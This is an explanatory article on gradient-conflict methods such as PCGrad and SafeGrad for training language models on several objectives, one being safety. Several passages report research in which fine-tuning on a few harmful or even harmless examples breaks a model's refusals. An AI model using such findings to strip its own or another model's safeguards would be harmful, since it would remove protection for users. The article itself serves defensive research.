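# Gradient-conflict methods for training on several objectives, and their use when one objective is safety

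## Training one model on several objectives

A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. In the simplest case, the developer has one measure of error and chooses every change to reduce it. Often, though, the same network has to do several things well, and a change that helps with one hurts another. Gradient-conflict methods compute a separate direction of improvement for each objective, check whether the directions conflict, and alter or reweight them before changing the parameters. Much of the early work applying these methods to deep networks dealt with image recognition and reinforcement learning. More recently, several groups have applied them to language models with safety as one of the objectives, to keep a model refusing harmful requests while it learns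 something else.

Gradient-conflict methods are part of the broader practice of multi-task learning. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to 1997 and describes the hope that related tasks carry information about each other. Estimating distances in a photograph and labelling what each pixel shows both require a network to pick out objects, so training on one can help with the other. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) mentions an early experiment in which a network got better at recognizing doors when it was also trained to recognize doorknobs. Gradient conflict occurs when tasks that share parameters interfere with each other instead.

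### Losses, gradients and steps

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the model does well on a set of examples and large when it does badly. Each objective has its own loss, written L₁, L₂ and so on, and all the losses are functions of the same θ. The gradient gᵢ of loss Lᵢ is a vector with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. This vector points in the direction of steepest increase, so a gradient step moves the opposite way, replacing θ with θ − h gᵢ, where the step size h (the learning rate) is a small positive number.

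Two gradients a and b can be compared using their inner product, a · b, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when this cosine is negative, and later work on language models uses the same test.

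Suppose now that the parameters move by −h d, where d may be any vector at all: one of the gradients, or some mixture of them. If h is small, loss i changes by about

−h (gᵢ · d).

This is the first-order Taylor approximation, and most of the theory in this area builds on it. Loss i falls when gᵢ · d is positive, rises when it is negative, and stays the same to first order when it is zero. The approximation treats the loss as linear. On a curved loss, its error grows roughly with the square of h, so a guarantee based on the approximation alone holds only for small steps.

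A single pair of vectors will serve as the example from here on. Imagine a model with just two parameters, a task gradient g₁ = (4, 0) and a safety gradient g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 4 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −2.4. Their lengths are 4 and 1, so the cosine is −0.6 and the gradients conflict. The obvious compromise is the plain average, (1.7, 0.4). Its inner product with g₁ is 6.8, but with g₂ it is −0.70, so a step along the average still raises the safety loss. For a step size of 0.01 the first-order rule predicts these changes:

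| Update vector d | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ alone: (4, 0) | −0.160 | +0.024 |
| g₂ alone: (−0.6, 0.8) | +0.024 | −0.010 |
| Plain average: (1.7, 0.4) | −0.068 | +0.007 |
| 0.2 g₁ + 0.8 g₂: (0.32, 0.64) | −0.013 | −0.003 |

The average works against g₂ here because g₁ is four times as long. If both gradients had length 1 and the same angle between them, the average would be (0.2, 0.4) and would lower both losses. The average of two equally long gradients never works against either of them. This is why Yu and colleagues say that conflict does no harm on its own, because the average is still a correct direction for lowering the sum of the losses. In the example, the sum falls by 0.061. But the safety loss can rise while the sum falls, which matters to a developer who cares about that loss separately.

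### The weighted sum and Pareto optimality

The last row of the table shows an easy fix. At this point, any safety weight between about 0.71 and 0.87 (with the rest on the task) lowers both losses. Training with fixed weights is called the weighted sum, or scalarization. The developer multiplies each loss by its chosen weight, adds the results, and trains on the total. But the gradients change from step to step, and the range of good weights changes with them. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) points out that in practice developers either search over weights, which takes a lot of compute, or fall back on a heuristic.

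When one model has the lower task loss and another the lower safety loss, it is unclear which is better. The standard criterion, Pareto dominance, does not rank such a pair. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and strictly better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, so any model that does better on one objective does worse on another. The loss values of all Pareto optimal models make up the Pareto front. This definition sets no minimum level of safety. A model with the lowest attainable task loss is Pareto optimal however dangerous it is, provided that no model with the same task loss is safer.

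Any model that truly minimizes a weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because a model that dominated it would have a smaller sum. Sener and Koltun's argument that minimizing a weighted sum is valid only if the tasks do not compete is therefore too strong, taken literally. The weighted sum does have a related limitation, which *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states more carefully: it finds only the convex parts of the Pareto front, and on a concave front it finds only the endpoints.

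Minimizing a weighted sum of losses can miss a balanced model whatever the weights. For example, if three models have task and safety losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), none dominates another. With weights w and 1 − w, the third model always has a weighted sum of 0.6, while the better of the other two has at most 0.5, so the third is never selected. Minimizing the largest weighted loss instead (Tchebycheff scalarization) would select it under equal weights, but the resulting function has kinks, which slow gradient training. Whether large networks have Pareto fronts of this shape is an empirical question.

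Nobody can compare a model with every other possible setting of its parameters, so the theory uses a local condition called Pareto stationarity. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls points that meet it Pareto-critical and gives the condition in two equivalent forms. The first is that no direction lowers every loss at once to first order. The second is that some convex combination of the gradients gᵢ is zero, meaning that Σ λᵢ gᵢ = 0 for some nonnegative weights λᵢ that sum to one.

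If a convex combination of the gradients is zero, then Σ λᵢ (gᵢ · d) is zero for every d. Numbers whose weighted average is zero cannot all be positive, so no d has a positive inner product with every gradient. Conversely, if no convex combination is zero, the shortest one has a positive inner product with every gradient, and subtracting a small multiple of it from the parameters lowers every loss. MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, uses this vector for its updates.

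A convex combination of two gradients can be zero only if one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. Neither is true in the example. The second entry of λ g₁ + (1 − λ) g₂ is 0.8 (1 − λ), which is zero only at λ = 1, where the first entry is 4. So the gradients conflict at a point that is not Pareto-stationary, and both objectives can still be improved at once.

Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but the converse needs strong assumptions. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) gives one sufficient condition, that all the losses are strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but the losses of neural networks are not. A proof that a method converges to a Pareto-stationary point therefore shows only that small steps from that point offer no further improvement on all objectives. A much better model may exist elsewhere. When one objective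 is safety, a model at the minimum of its safety loss has a safety gradient of zero, which is enough to make it Pareto-stationary even if it has learned nothing about the new task.

### How developers fine-tune a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on prompts paired with the responses it should learn to give. The model assigns each response token a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the dataset. In safety training, the prompts are typically harmful requests and the responses are refusals.

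Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute, so many developers train a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable term to them. For a d × k weight matrix W, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a rank of 8 means training about 197,000 numbers instead of 151 million. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a threefold reduction in GPU memory. With adapters, g₁ and g₂ are gradients with respect to A and B only, so they are much shorter vectors to store and compare.

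Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from comparisons. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's choices between responses and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. For a prompt with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

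−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺) / q(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / q(y⁻) ) ] ).

Here p is the probability under the model in training and q the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The logistic function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β controls how close the model should stay to the reference. A gradient step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. DPO's loss is differentiable, so a developer can compute its gradient and compare it with the gradient of any other differentiable loss.

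### Three situations in which safety is an objective

In the most studied case, the model is already safe before the training starts. A provider offers fine-tuning as a service, in which customers upload data and the provider trains a copy of its model on the data and hosts the result. A few harmful examples in a customer's data can be enough to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that the provider also has a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe responses (100 of them in their experiments, against 1,000 examples from the customer). The provider can then compute a task loss on the customer's data and a safety loss on the trusted set. They describe earlier defences as equivalent to training on the task loss plus ρ times the safety loss, for some fixed ρ. In this setting the provider wants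 to protect safety, so the task gradient is the one to alter.

In the second situation, a capable model still needs safety training, and the concern is instead that this training will harm its general performance. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on safety data can make a model less truthful or less helpful in general, a decline called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards. Such a score is often not differentiable, so it has no gradient to protect. The paper therefore substitutes a few small datasets for abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, each with an ordinary loss. It adds that gradient interference explains only part of the tax, since poor data or badly calibrated refusals can also cause it, and changing the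 gradients will not obviously fix those problems.

A model can also be trained for helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time, so that neither is an existing behavior to preserve. Chen and colleagues do this with two DPO losses, one for each criterion, each with its own preferred and rejected responses. The two rankings may well disagree. For example, a detailed answer to a dangerous question could be preferred for helpfulness and rejected for harmlessness. The developer sets a weight for each criterion, and the update rule has to respect those weights. In the example, g₁ becomes the helpfulness gradient and g₂ the harmlessness gradient. The arithmetic is unchanged, but it is no longer obvious which gradient should take priority.

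### A short history

The mathematics predates its use in deep learning. Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, extended gradient descent to several objectives without having to weight them. In 2012 Désidéri, in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to construct a direction that lowers every objective and proved convergence to a Pareto-stationary point. Sener and Koltun applied that algorithm to deep multi-task networks in 2018, with as many as 40 tasks. PCGrad, which projects conflicting gradients, followed in 2020, and CAGrad, which looks for a less conflicting update near the average gradient, in 2021. Work on the safety of language models began using these ideas in about 2025. Yi and colleagues published their method for fine-tuning services in August 2025. In January 2026 *Understanding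 and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reported that safety gradients were mostly negatively correlated even with those of harmless mathematics and coding data. Sun and colleagues published their work on the alignment tax in February 2026, and Chen and colleagues adapted CAGrad to preference training that year. *NeuronGuard*, from August 2026, also covers fine-tuning on user data, and randomly picks which of the two gradients to project whenever they conflict.

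## Measuring whether safety and task gradients conflict

Before choosing a method to deal with gradient conflict, a developer can check for conflict by computing the cosine between the safety and task gradients. The cosine depends a good deal on how the developer measures it, and the published cosines for safety come from quite different setups.

### Taking the measurement

The developer draws one batch of task examples and one of safety examples, then computes the gradient of each loss separately at the same parameters θ. SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues' method for fine-tuning services, does this at every training step and removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. SafeGrad uses batches of 10, while SPF, a similar method from *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, uses 64 task examples and one safety example per step.

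The gradients should cover exactly the parameters that training will change, because two gradients can conflict over all of a model's weights and agree over those of a low-rank adapter, or the reverse. LoRA trains two matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to the model's weights. Because B starts at zero, the gradient with respect to A is also zero at the first step, so a cosine measured there depends only on the gradient with respect to B.

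A developer can check for conflict between the whole gradient vectors or within each layer. *Towards Layer-Wise Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) gives both definitions and credits the layer version to Shi and colleagues. Under that version, two gradients conflict in a layer if the cosine between their entries for that layer is negative. The inner product of the whole vectors is the sum of the layers' inner products, so agreement in some layers can hide conflict in others. If the middle layers contribute +3 and the last layer −1, the total is +2 and the whole-vector test finds no conflict, even though the gradients conflict in the last layer. Once the gradients exist, the layer figures take almost no extra computation.

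The cosine between the task and safety gradients also changes during training, so measuring it at a single checkpoint can mislead. Measuring about every fifty steps over a short trial run is probably enough for a diagnosis, whereas a method like SafeGrad needs both gradients at every step. It helps to draw a second, independent batch for each objective at each measurement, because the cosine between two task gradients from different batches shows how noisy the task gradient is. Without that figure, the cosine between the task and safety gradients is hard to interpret.

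### Reading a cosine

The spread of the cosine over many pairs of batches is a better guide than the number of parameters to whether a measured cosine could be due to chance. Two random vectors in d dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√d in absolute value, or roughly 0.0003 for ten million parameters. A measured cosine of −0.16 is some 500 times that size, but the comparison assumes that the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, and gradients of language models are not. If the squared length of both gradients lies mostly in the same 100 directions, chance alone gives cosines of about 1/√100, or 0.1.

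*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained a network to predict resistivity and hardness together, and computed the cosine between the two task gradients at each training step, over five random seeds and 200 epochs (passes through the data). The mean cosine was −0.0002 ± 0.028. The paper calls the gradients essentially orthogonal, which seems right, but also takes the minus sign as a hint of slight conflict, consistent with the worse predictions from joint training. The spread is 140 times the mean, so the sign may be noise, and even if it were real, a cosine that small could hardly explain the worse predictions.

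Batch noise makes cosines smaller than they should be. Write the measured task gradient as G₁ + e₁, where G₁ is the gradient over all the task data and e₁ is the error from using only one batch, and write the safety gradient as G₂ + e₂ in the same way. If the two errors are independent and average to zero, the inner product of the measured gradients equals G₁ · G₂ on average. But the errors make both vectors longer, and the cosine divides by their lengths. Let s₁ be the signal share of the task gradient, meaning |G₁|² divided by the average squared length of the measured gradient, and define s₂ likewise for safety. Then

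measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(s₁ s₂).

Suppose the true cosine is −0.6, as in the two-parameter example, and the signal shares are s₁ = 0.1 for a batch of 10 task examples and s₂ = 0.4 for the safety batch. The developer then measures a cosine of about −0.6 × √(0.1 × 0.4) = −0.12. With 90 task examples, the squared length of the noise in the task gradient falls to a ninth of its former value and s₁ rises to 0.5. The measured cosine is now about −0.27, although the true cosine is still −0.6. The developer can use the second batches to correct for this, because the cosine between two independent task gradients is about s₁. Dividing the measured cosine by √(s₁ s₂) estimates the true one, though only roughly when the shares are small. The formula fails if both losses use the same examples, because their errors are then not independent.

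Noise often flips the sign of the cosine at a single step, although it does not change the sign of the average. If the cosines average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the steps will show no conflict. If they average zero, a method that reacts to every negative cosine will intervene at about half the steps, even though the objectives do not conflict on average.

Even a small negative cosine between the task and safety gradients can matter, because its effect can add up over many steps. Projecting the task gradient to be orthogonal to the safety gradient removes a share of its squared length equal to the squared cosine. At −0.16 this is only 2.6%, compared with 36% in the two-parameter example. But if the safety gradient kept its direction for 1,000 steps of equal length, a component of 0.16 against safety at each step would move the model 160 step lengths against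 safety. In contrast, 1,000 steps in independent random directions would move it only about 32 step lengths from where it started. In real training the safety gradient turns and successive task gradients are not independent, so these figures only illustrate why squared length is a poor measure of harm.

Whether ordinary training would raise the safety loss also depends on the lengths of the gradients. With equal weights, a step along g₁ + g₂ raises the safety loss only if the task gradient is more than 1/|cosine| times as long as the safety gradient. At a cosine of −0.16, it must be more than 6.25 times as long. If the safety loss has only a tenth of the weight, the task gradient need only be more than 0.625 times as long. Developers should therefore record both lengths along with the cosine.

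### Two measurements that disagree about harmless data

Yi and colleagues measured how the cosine changes as a customer's dataset contains more harmful examples. By default, they train Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, with a rank-8 adapter and use a sentiment classification task (SST2) as the harmless part of the data. The last two columns below follow from their cosines by the rules above.

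| Harmful ratio | Cosine | Squared length that projection removes | Length ratio above which the plain sum raises the safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | none | no such ratio |
| 25% | −0.05 | 0.3% | 20 |
| 50% | −0.09 | 0.8% | 11 |
| 75% | −0.13 | 1.7% | 7.7 |
| 100% | −0.16 | 2.6% | 6.3 |

The trend is regular and in the expected direction, since the gradient of a mixed batch is the average of its examples' gradients. Yi and colleagues give one number per ratio, without a spread or the number of batches behind it, so it is unclear whether 0.02 differs from zero. A separate plot for the 25% dataset gives stronger evidence that harmful data conflicts with safety, because the cosine stays below zero throughout training. Some of the trend could still come from noise. Harmful examples may all push the model in similar directions, which would give a fully harmful batch a higher share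 of signal in its gradient and move the measured cosine further from zero. Yi and colleagues conclude that harmful data creates the conflict and that harmless data does not conflict with safety.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* concludes instead that even harmless data pulls a model away from its safety training. It tracked the cosine between the safety gradient and the gradient of harmful, mathematical or coding data step by step on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine was strongly negative for harmful data. For mathematics (GSM8K word problems) and code (writing database queries in SQL), it oscillated around zero but was negative more often than positive.

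It also looked at the shape of the gradients. The gradient for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size. If a few pieces hold most of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values), the gradient acts along only a few directions. Safety gradients turned out to be far more concentrated than the others. This is the share of energy in the top ten directions:

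| Model | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 32% | 40% |

At 100 directions, the Llama figures are 96%, 77% and 70%. The paper also reports that the main directions of a safety gradient from one example overlap with those from a full batch by more than 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives this as the reason SPF uses a single safety example. But the overlap compares sets of directions and ignores signs and sizes, so it does not mean that the two gradients have a cosine of 0.8.

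Part of the concentration may arise because refusals are short and similar, rather than because they concern safety. Each token position adds one rank-one piece to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a short prompt with a one-line refusal cannot produce a high-rank gradient, and refusals resemble each other much more than solutions to mathematics problems do. A comparison with short, formulaic answers unrelated to safety would help to separate the two explanations. The same caution applies to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a similar pattern in the Fisher matrix. This matrix averages the outer products of single-example gradients, and researchers often use it to approximate the curvature of the loss. Its top direction held 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for science questions, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

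The two setups used different models and tasks, which could explain their disagreement over harmless data. Labelling a film review as positive or negative takes one word, while writing mathematics solutions or SQL queries trains the model to give long, complete answers, which is closer to the opposite of refusing. Ordinary fine-tuning did more damage with the SQL data than with the mathematics data. After five epochs, Llama's attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 28.5% with the SQL data and to 7.6% with the mathematics data.

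The safety losses differ too, and I suspect this matters more than it first appears to.

SafeGrad's default safety loss is a KL divergence that measures how far the model's token probabilities on safety prompts have moved from the original model's. Both the loss and its gradient are zero when fine-tuning starts. Later, the gradient points roughly back towards the original behaviour, and a negative cosine means that the task is still pushing the model away from it. SPF instead uses the ordinary loss on a fixed refusal. Its gradient is not zero at the start, even if the model would already refuse in different words. Part of that gradient reflects the refusal's wording and length, so some of the conflict with mathematics and code may come from differences in style.

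Sample size and reporting may explain the rest of the difference. A gradient from one safety example is noisier than one from a batch, and a trace that oscillates around zero could easily have an average close to 0.02. The two sets of results therefore differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Running both safety losses on one model and one task, with repeated batches, would settle most of the disagreement.

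### Interference in finished models

A gradient cosine describes a single training step, whereas Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied trained models. They started with six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and trained them as reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them. They trained each model separately on helpfulness comparisons, on harmlessness comparisons, and on both, with three random seeds each time, which produced 54 reward models. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that keeps the two kinds separate.

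The mixed models, which were trained on both objectives, often did worse than the specialists. Tanwar and Atanasova measure retention, the share of test items a mixed model gets right among those that at least one specialist gets right. Retention averaged 0.567 on 17 helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on eight harmlessness tasks. It varied widely between tasks, and was 0.87 for refusing offensive requests but only about 0.24 on a test with deliberately misleading answers. Retention is a harsh measure because the specialists often disagree, and the mixed model cannot match both. Two models trained on the same data from different seeds would also score below 1, and their retention would be a useful baseline.

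Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons is easier to interpret. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model scored below the specialists' average by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. Larger models may have enough capacity for both objectives. But the GPT-2 models do not show the same trend, and results for the largest of them varied a lot between seeds.

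Tanwar and Atanasova also traced the interference to particular neurons. About half of the most active neurons were common to the helpful and harmless specialists, compared with 30% in a random baseline. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off neurons specific to one objective lowered them by about 1 point or less. They also copied activations from each specialist in turn into the mixed model's shared neurons. The two specialists' activations tended to shift results on harmlessness tasks in opposite directions, but their effect on helpfulness tasks was close to zero. These results are good evidence that the objectives interfere in small models, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not measure gradients, so the results don't show whether gradient conflict during training was the cause.

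### What a negative cosine can predict

Research outside safety gives little reason to expect the cosine between two tasks' gradients to predict whether training on one will harm the other. *ForkMerge* (2023) took a partly trained model, applied one update that combined a target task with an auxiliary task, and compared the benefit to the target task with the cosine between the gradients. The two were not strongly correlated, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. The paper suggests that a conflicting gradient can act like regularization, slowing the fall in training loss but also reducing overfitting. The effect on the target task also depended heavily on the auxiliary task's weight.

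*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) also found that the effect of conflict on the training loss is not enough to explain how well a task does in joint training. More conflict was associated with a sharper loss surface and more variable gradients, so the cosine does carry some information. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) described the link between conflict and worse results as still poorly understood for models that handle every task as text.

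Guo and colleagues tested the link between gradient conflict and loss of safety by fine-tuning aligned models on small sets of harmless examples, chosen at random, for high conflict with safety, or for low conflict. All three kinds of set broke the models' refusals to a similar degree. Across their experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They conclude that conflicting examples are sufficient but not necessary to cause the collapse in safety. Developers therefore can't rely on filtering out the examples with the most negative cosines to keep a model safe.

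The result does not rule out conflict that develops later in training, because the examples were ranked beforehand. Safety can also deteriorate without any conflict. A model that already refuses reliably sits near a minimum of its safety loss, where the safety gradient is small and its direction is mostly noise. Moving away from a minimum raises the loss through curvature, which the first-order rule leaves out. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* shows that a step of size h along a vector d exactly orthogonal to the safety gradient can still raise the safety loss by up to ½ L h² |d|², where L is an upper limit on the curvature. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised their curvature measure for safety 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Fine-tuning may therefore increase how much the safety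 loss can rise in this way.

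## Projecting conflicting gradients: PCGrad

When two gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients") subtracts from each the part that works against the other. It does this at every training step and adds no new settings. It guarantees that a small enough step raises neither loss when there are two objectives, but not when there are three or more.

### The algorithm

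At each step, the developer computes the gradient of every loss at the same parameters and keeps the originals. Yu and colleagues then apply these steps:

1. Take objective i and make a working copy gᵢ′ of its gradient.
2. Go through the other objectives in random order.
3. For each other objective j, compute gᵢ′ · gⱼ, where gⱼ is the original gradient. If the result is negative, replace gᵢ′ with gᵢ′ − (gᵢ′ · gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ. Otherwise leave gᵢ′ alone.
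4. After doing this for every objective, add up the altered gradients and pass the sum to the optimizer in place of the ordinary gradient.

The subtraction in step 3 projects gᵢ′ onto the plane perpendicular to gⱼ, so their inner product becomes zero. Liu and colleagues average the altered gradients instead of adding them, which changes only the length of the update.

In the two-parameter example, the task gradient g₁ = (4, 0) and the safety gradient g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) have an inner product of −2.4. The squared length of g₂ is 1, so the task gradient becomes (4, 0) + 2.4 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (2.56, 1.92). The squared length of g₁ is 16, so the safety gradient becomes (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.15 × (4, 0) = (0, 0.8). Their mean is (1.28, 1.36), which has an inner product of 5.12 with g₁ and 0.32 with g₂. With a step size of 0.01, the task loss falls by 0.051 and the safety loss by 0.003, whereas the plain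 average raised the safety loss by 0.007. The sum of the losses falls slightly less than with the plain average, by 0.054 instead of 0.061.

When two gradients conflict, the inner product of the summed update with g₁ is |g₁|² (1 − cos²), and with g₂ it is |g₂|² (1 − cos²). To first order, each loss therefore falls by a fraction 1 − cos² of the decrease that a step along its own gradient would give, which is 64% here. PCGrad removes part of both gradients, whereas SafeGrad alters only the task gradient.

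For two conflicting gradients the update is also a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. Writing R for |g₁| / |g₂|, Yu and colleagues show that it equals

(1 − cos / R) g₁ + (1 − R cos) g₂.

In the example, the PCGrad update is 1.15 g₁ + 3.4 g₂. Safety gets 75% of the weight, within the 71% to 87% range that lowers both losses. PCGrad always increases the shorter gradient's weight more, but the scale of each loss still matters. If the developer multiplied the safety loss by ten, the altered task gradient would stay at (2.56, 1.92), while the altered safety gradient would grow to (0, 8) and dominate the update. The developer therefore still has to decide how much each objective counts.

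### When one PCGrad step beats a plain step

Yu and colleagues propose that conflict between gradients does harm when it coincides with very unequal gradient lengths and high curvature, a combination they call the "tragic triad". They need the other two conditions because the plain sum of the gradients can still be a correct direction when the gradients conflict. The longer gradient dominates the sum. If the losses also curve steeply upwards along the step, the dominant objective improves less, and the other worsens more, than their gradients predict. They illustrate this with two losses shaped like deep, curved valleys, where the Adam optimizer stalls at a point that has all three features.

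Their theorem on a single step needs two quantities. The first measures how similar the gradient lengths are:

Φ = 2 |g₁| |g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²),

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as they diverge. The second is

ξ = (1 − cos²) |g₁ − g₂|² / |g₁ + g₂|².

Let L be an upper limit on the curvature of the total loss, and ℓ a lower limit on its average curvature along the plain step. One PCGrad step then leaves the total loss no higher than one plain step does if

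- cos ≤ −Φ, so the conflict is strong relative to the similarity in length;
- ℓ ≥ ξL, so the curvature is high;
- h ≥ 2 / (ℓ − ξL), so the step size is large.

Multiplying out the terms shows that ξ is the squared length of PCGrad's update divided by that of the plain sum. Since ℓ cannot exceed L, the second condition can hold only if PCGrad's update is at most as long as the plain sum. In the running example, the first condition holds because −0.6 is below −0.47. The second fails because ξ is 1.14, which is greater than 1, so the theorem does not apply at any step size.

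The condition on the step size limits the theorem more than it first appears to. Yu and colleagues call a large step size desirable because it speeds up learning. However, the theorem requires a step size of at least 2 / (ℓ − ξL), which is never below 2/ℓ, and an inequality in their proof implies that a plain step that large does not lower the total loss. Suppose the gradients have lengths 4 and 1 and a cosine of −0.9, and the total loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. Then ξ is 0.47 and the step size must be at least 3.77. At 3.77, the plain step raises the total loss by 32.6 and the PCGrad step raises it by 20.5. At a step size of 1, the plain step lowers the total loss by 4.9 and the PCGrad step lowers it by only 0.9. The theorem shows that PCGrad can do better than a plain step when the learning rate is too large, which is a weaker claim than that it does better when the rate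 is well chosen.

An appendix adds a second case in which PCGrad lowers the total loss more than a plain gradient step does. This case requires milder conflict (a cosine between −Φ and 0) and small steps. PCGrad's update is then longer than the plain sum of the gradients, and to first order a plain step of the same length would lower the total loss even more, so the gain could come from an effectively higher learning rate.

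To see whether the conditions occur in practice, Yu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a target and press a button. Over the first 100 iterations, the estimated curvature was positive and rising, and the first condition held for most steps with conflicting gradients until the robot began to learn the second task. They also checked how often ξ was at most 1, but not whether the step size was large enough for the theorem.

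### Convergence for two losses

Another theorem covers a whole training run. Suppose both losses are convex, so that any local minimum is a global one, and the curvature of their sum never exceeds L. With a step size of at most 1/L, every PCGrad step on conflicting gradients lowers the total loss by at least

½ h (1 − cos²) |g₁ + g₂|².

Training therefore approaches the minimum of the total loss unless it reaches a point where the cosine is −1 and this bound is zero. No step size satisfies both theorems, because the comparison with a plain gradient step requires a step size of at least 2/L, which is larger than the convergence theorem allows.

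PCGrad stalls at points where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Such points are Pareto-stationary. With a task gradient g₁ = (4, 0) and a safety gradient g₂ = (−1, 0), each projection removes the entire gradient, so the update is zero. The plain sum, (3, 0), would keep lowering the task loss at the expense of safety. A developer who wants the lowest total loss would consider the stall a failure, but one who wants safety never to get worse might welcome it. The theorem does not determine how safe the model is when training stalls.

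Yu and colleagues correctly argue that a cosine of exactly −1 is unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy, but near such a point the projections leave little except the noise. The proofs also assume exact gradients. With batches, PCGrad tests noisy gradients for conflict and projects them, and the average of many projected gradients generally differs from the projection of the average gradient.

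For two non-convex losses, the relevant case for neural networks, the appendix proves that PCGrad either reaches a cosine of −1 or finds a point where the gradient of the total loss is nearly zero. The bound on the number of steps is proportional to 1 / (1 − cos²), using the most negative cosine reached during training. This factor is 1.6 at a cosine of −0.6 and about 50 at −0.99. Yu and colleagues saw no such slowdown in experiments on indoor scenes.

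### Three or more objectives

A later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Take g₁ = (−1, −2, 1), g₂ = (1, 0, 0) and g₃ = (−1, 1, 0). Each pair has an inner product of −1, so all three gradients conflict. The outcome for g₁ depends on which of the others comes first:

| Order | After one projection | After both | Inner product with g₂ | Inner product with g₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
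| g₂, then g₃ | (0, −2, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| g₃, then g₂ | (−1.5, −1.5, 1) | (0, −1.5, 1) | 0 | −1.5 |

In the first row, projecting against g₂ removes the conflict with g₂. Projecting against g₃ then adds a multiple of g₃, which conflicts with g₂, so the inner product with g₂ returns to −1, and PCGrad does not recheck earlier conflicts.

The final update can then make an objective worse. If each objective's gradient is projected against the others in numerical order, the altered gradients add up to (−0.75, −0.08, 1.33). The inner product of this sum with g₂ is −0.75, so the second loss rises. Random ordering does not fix the problem here, because the average update over all orders raises both the second and third losses. Yet the direction (1, 2, 6) would improve all three objectives, since its inner product with each gradient is 1.

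If g₂ were the safety gradient, the developer would lose the protection PCGrad was meant to provide. With one safety loss and several task losses, it is therefore better to sum the task losses first, then apply PCGrad to the safety gradient and the gradient of that sum. The two-gradient guarantee then covers safety and the combined task loss, although individual tasks can still get worse.

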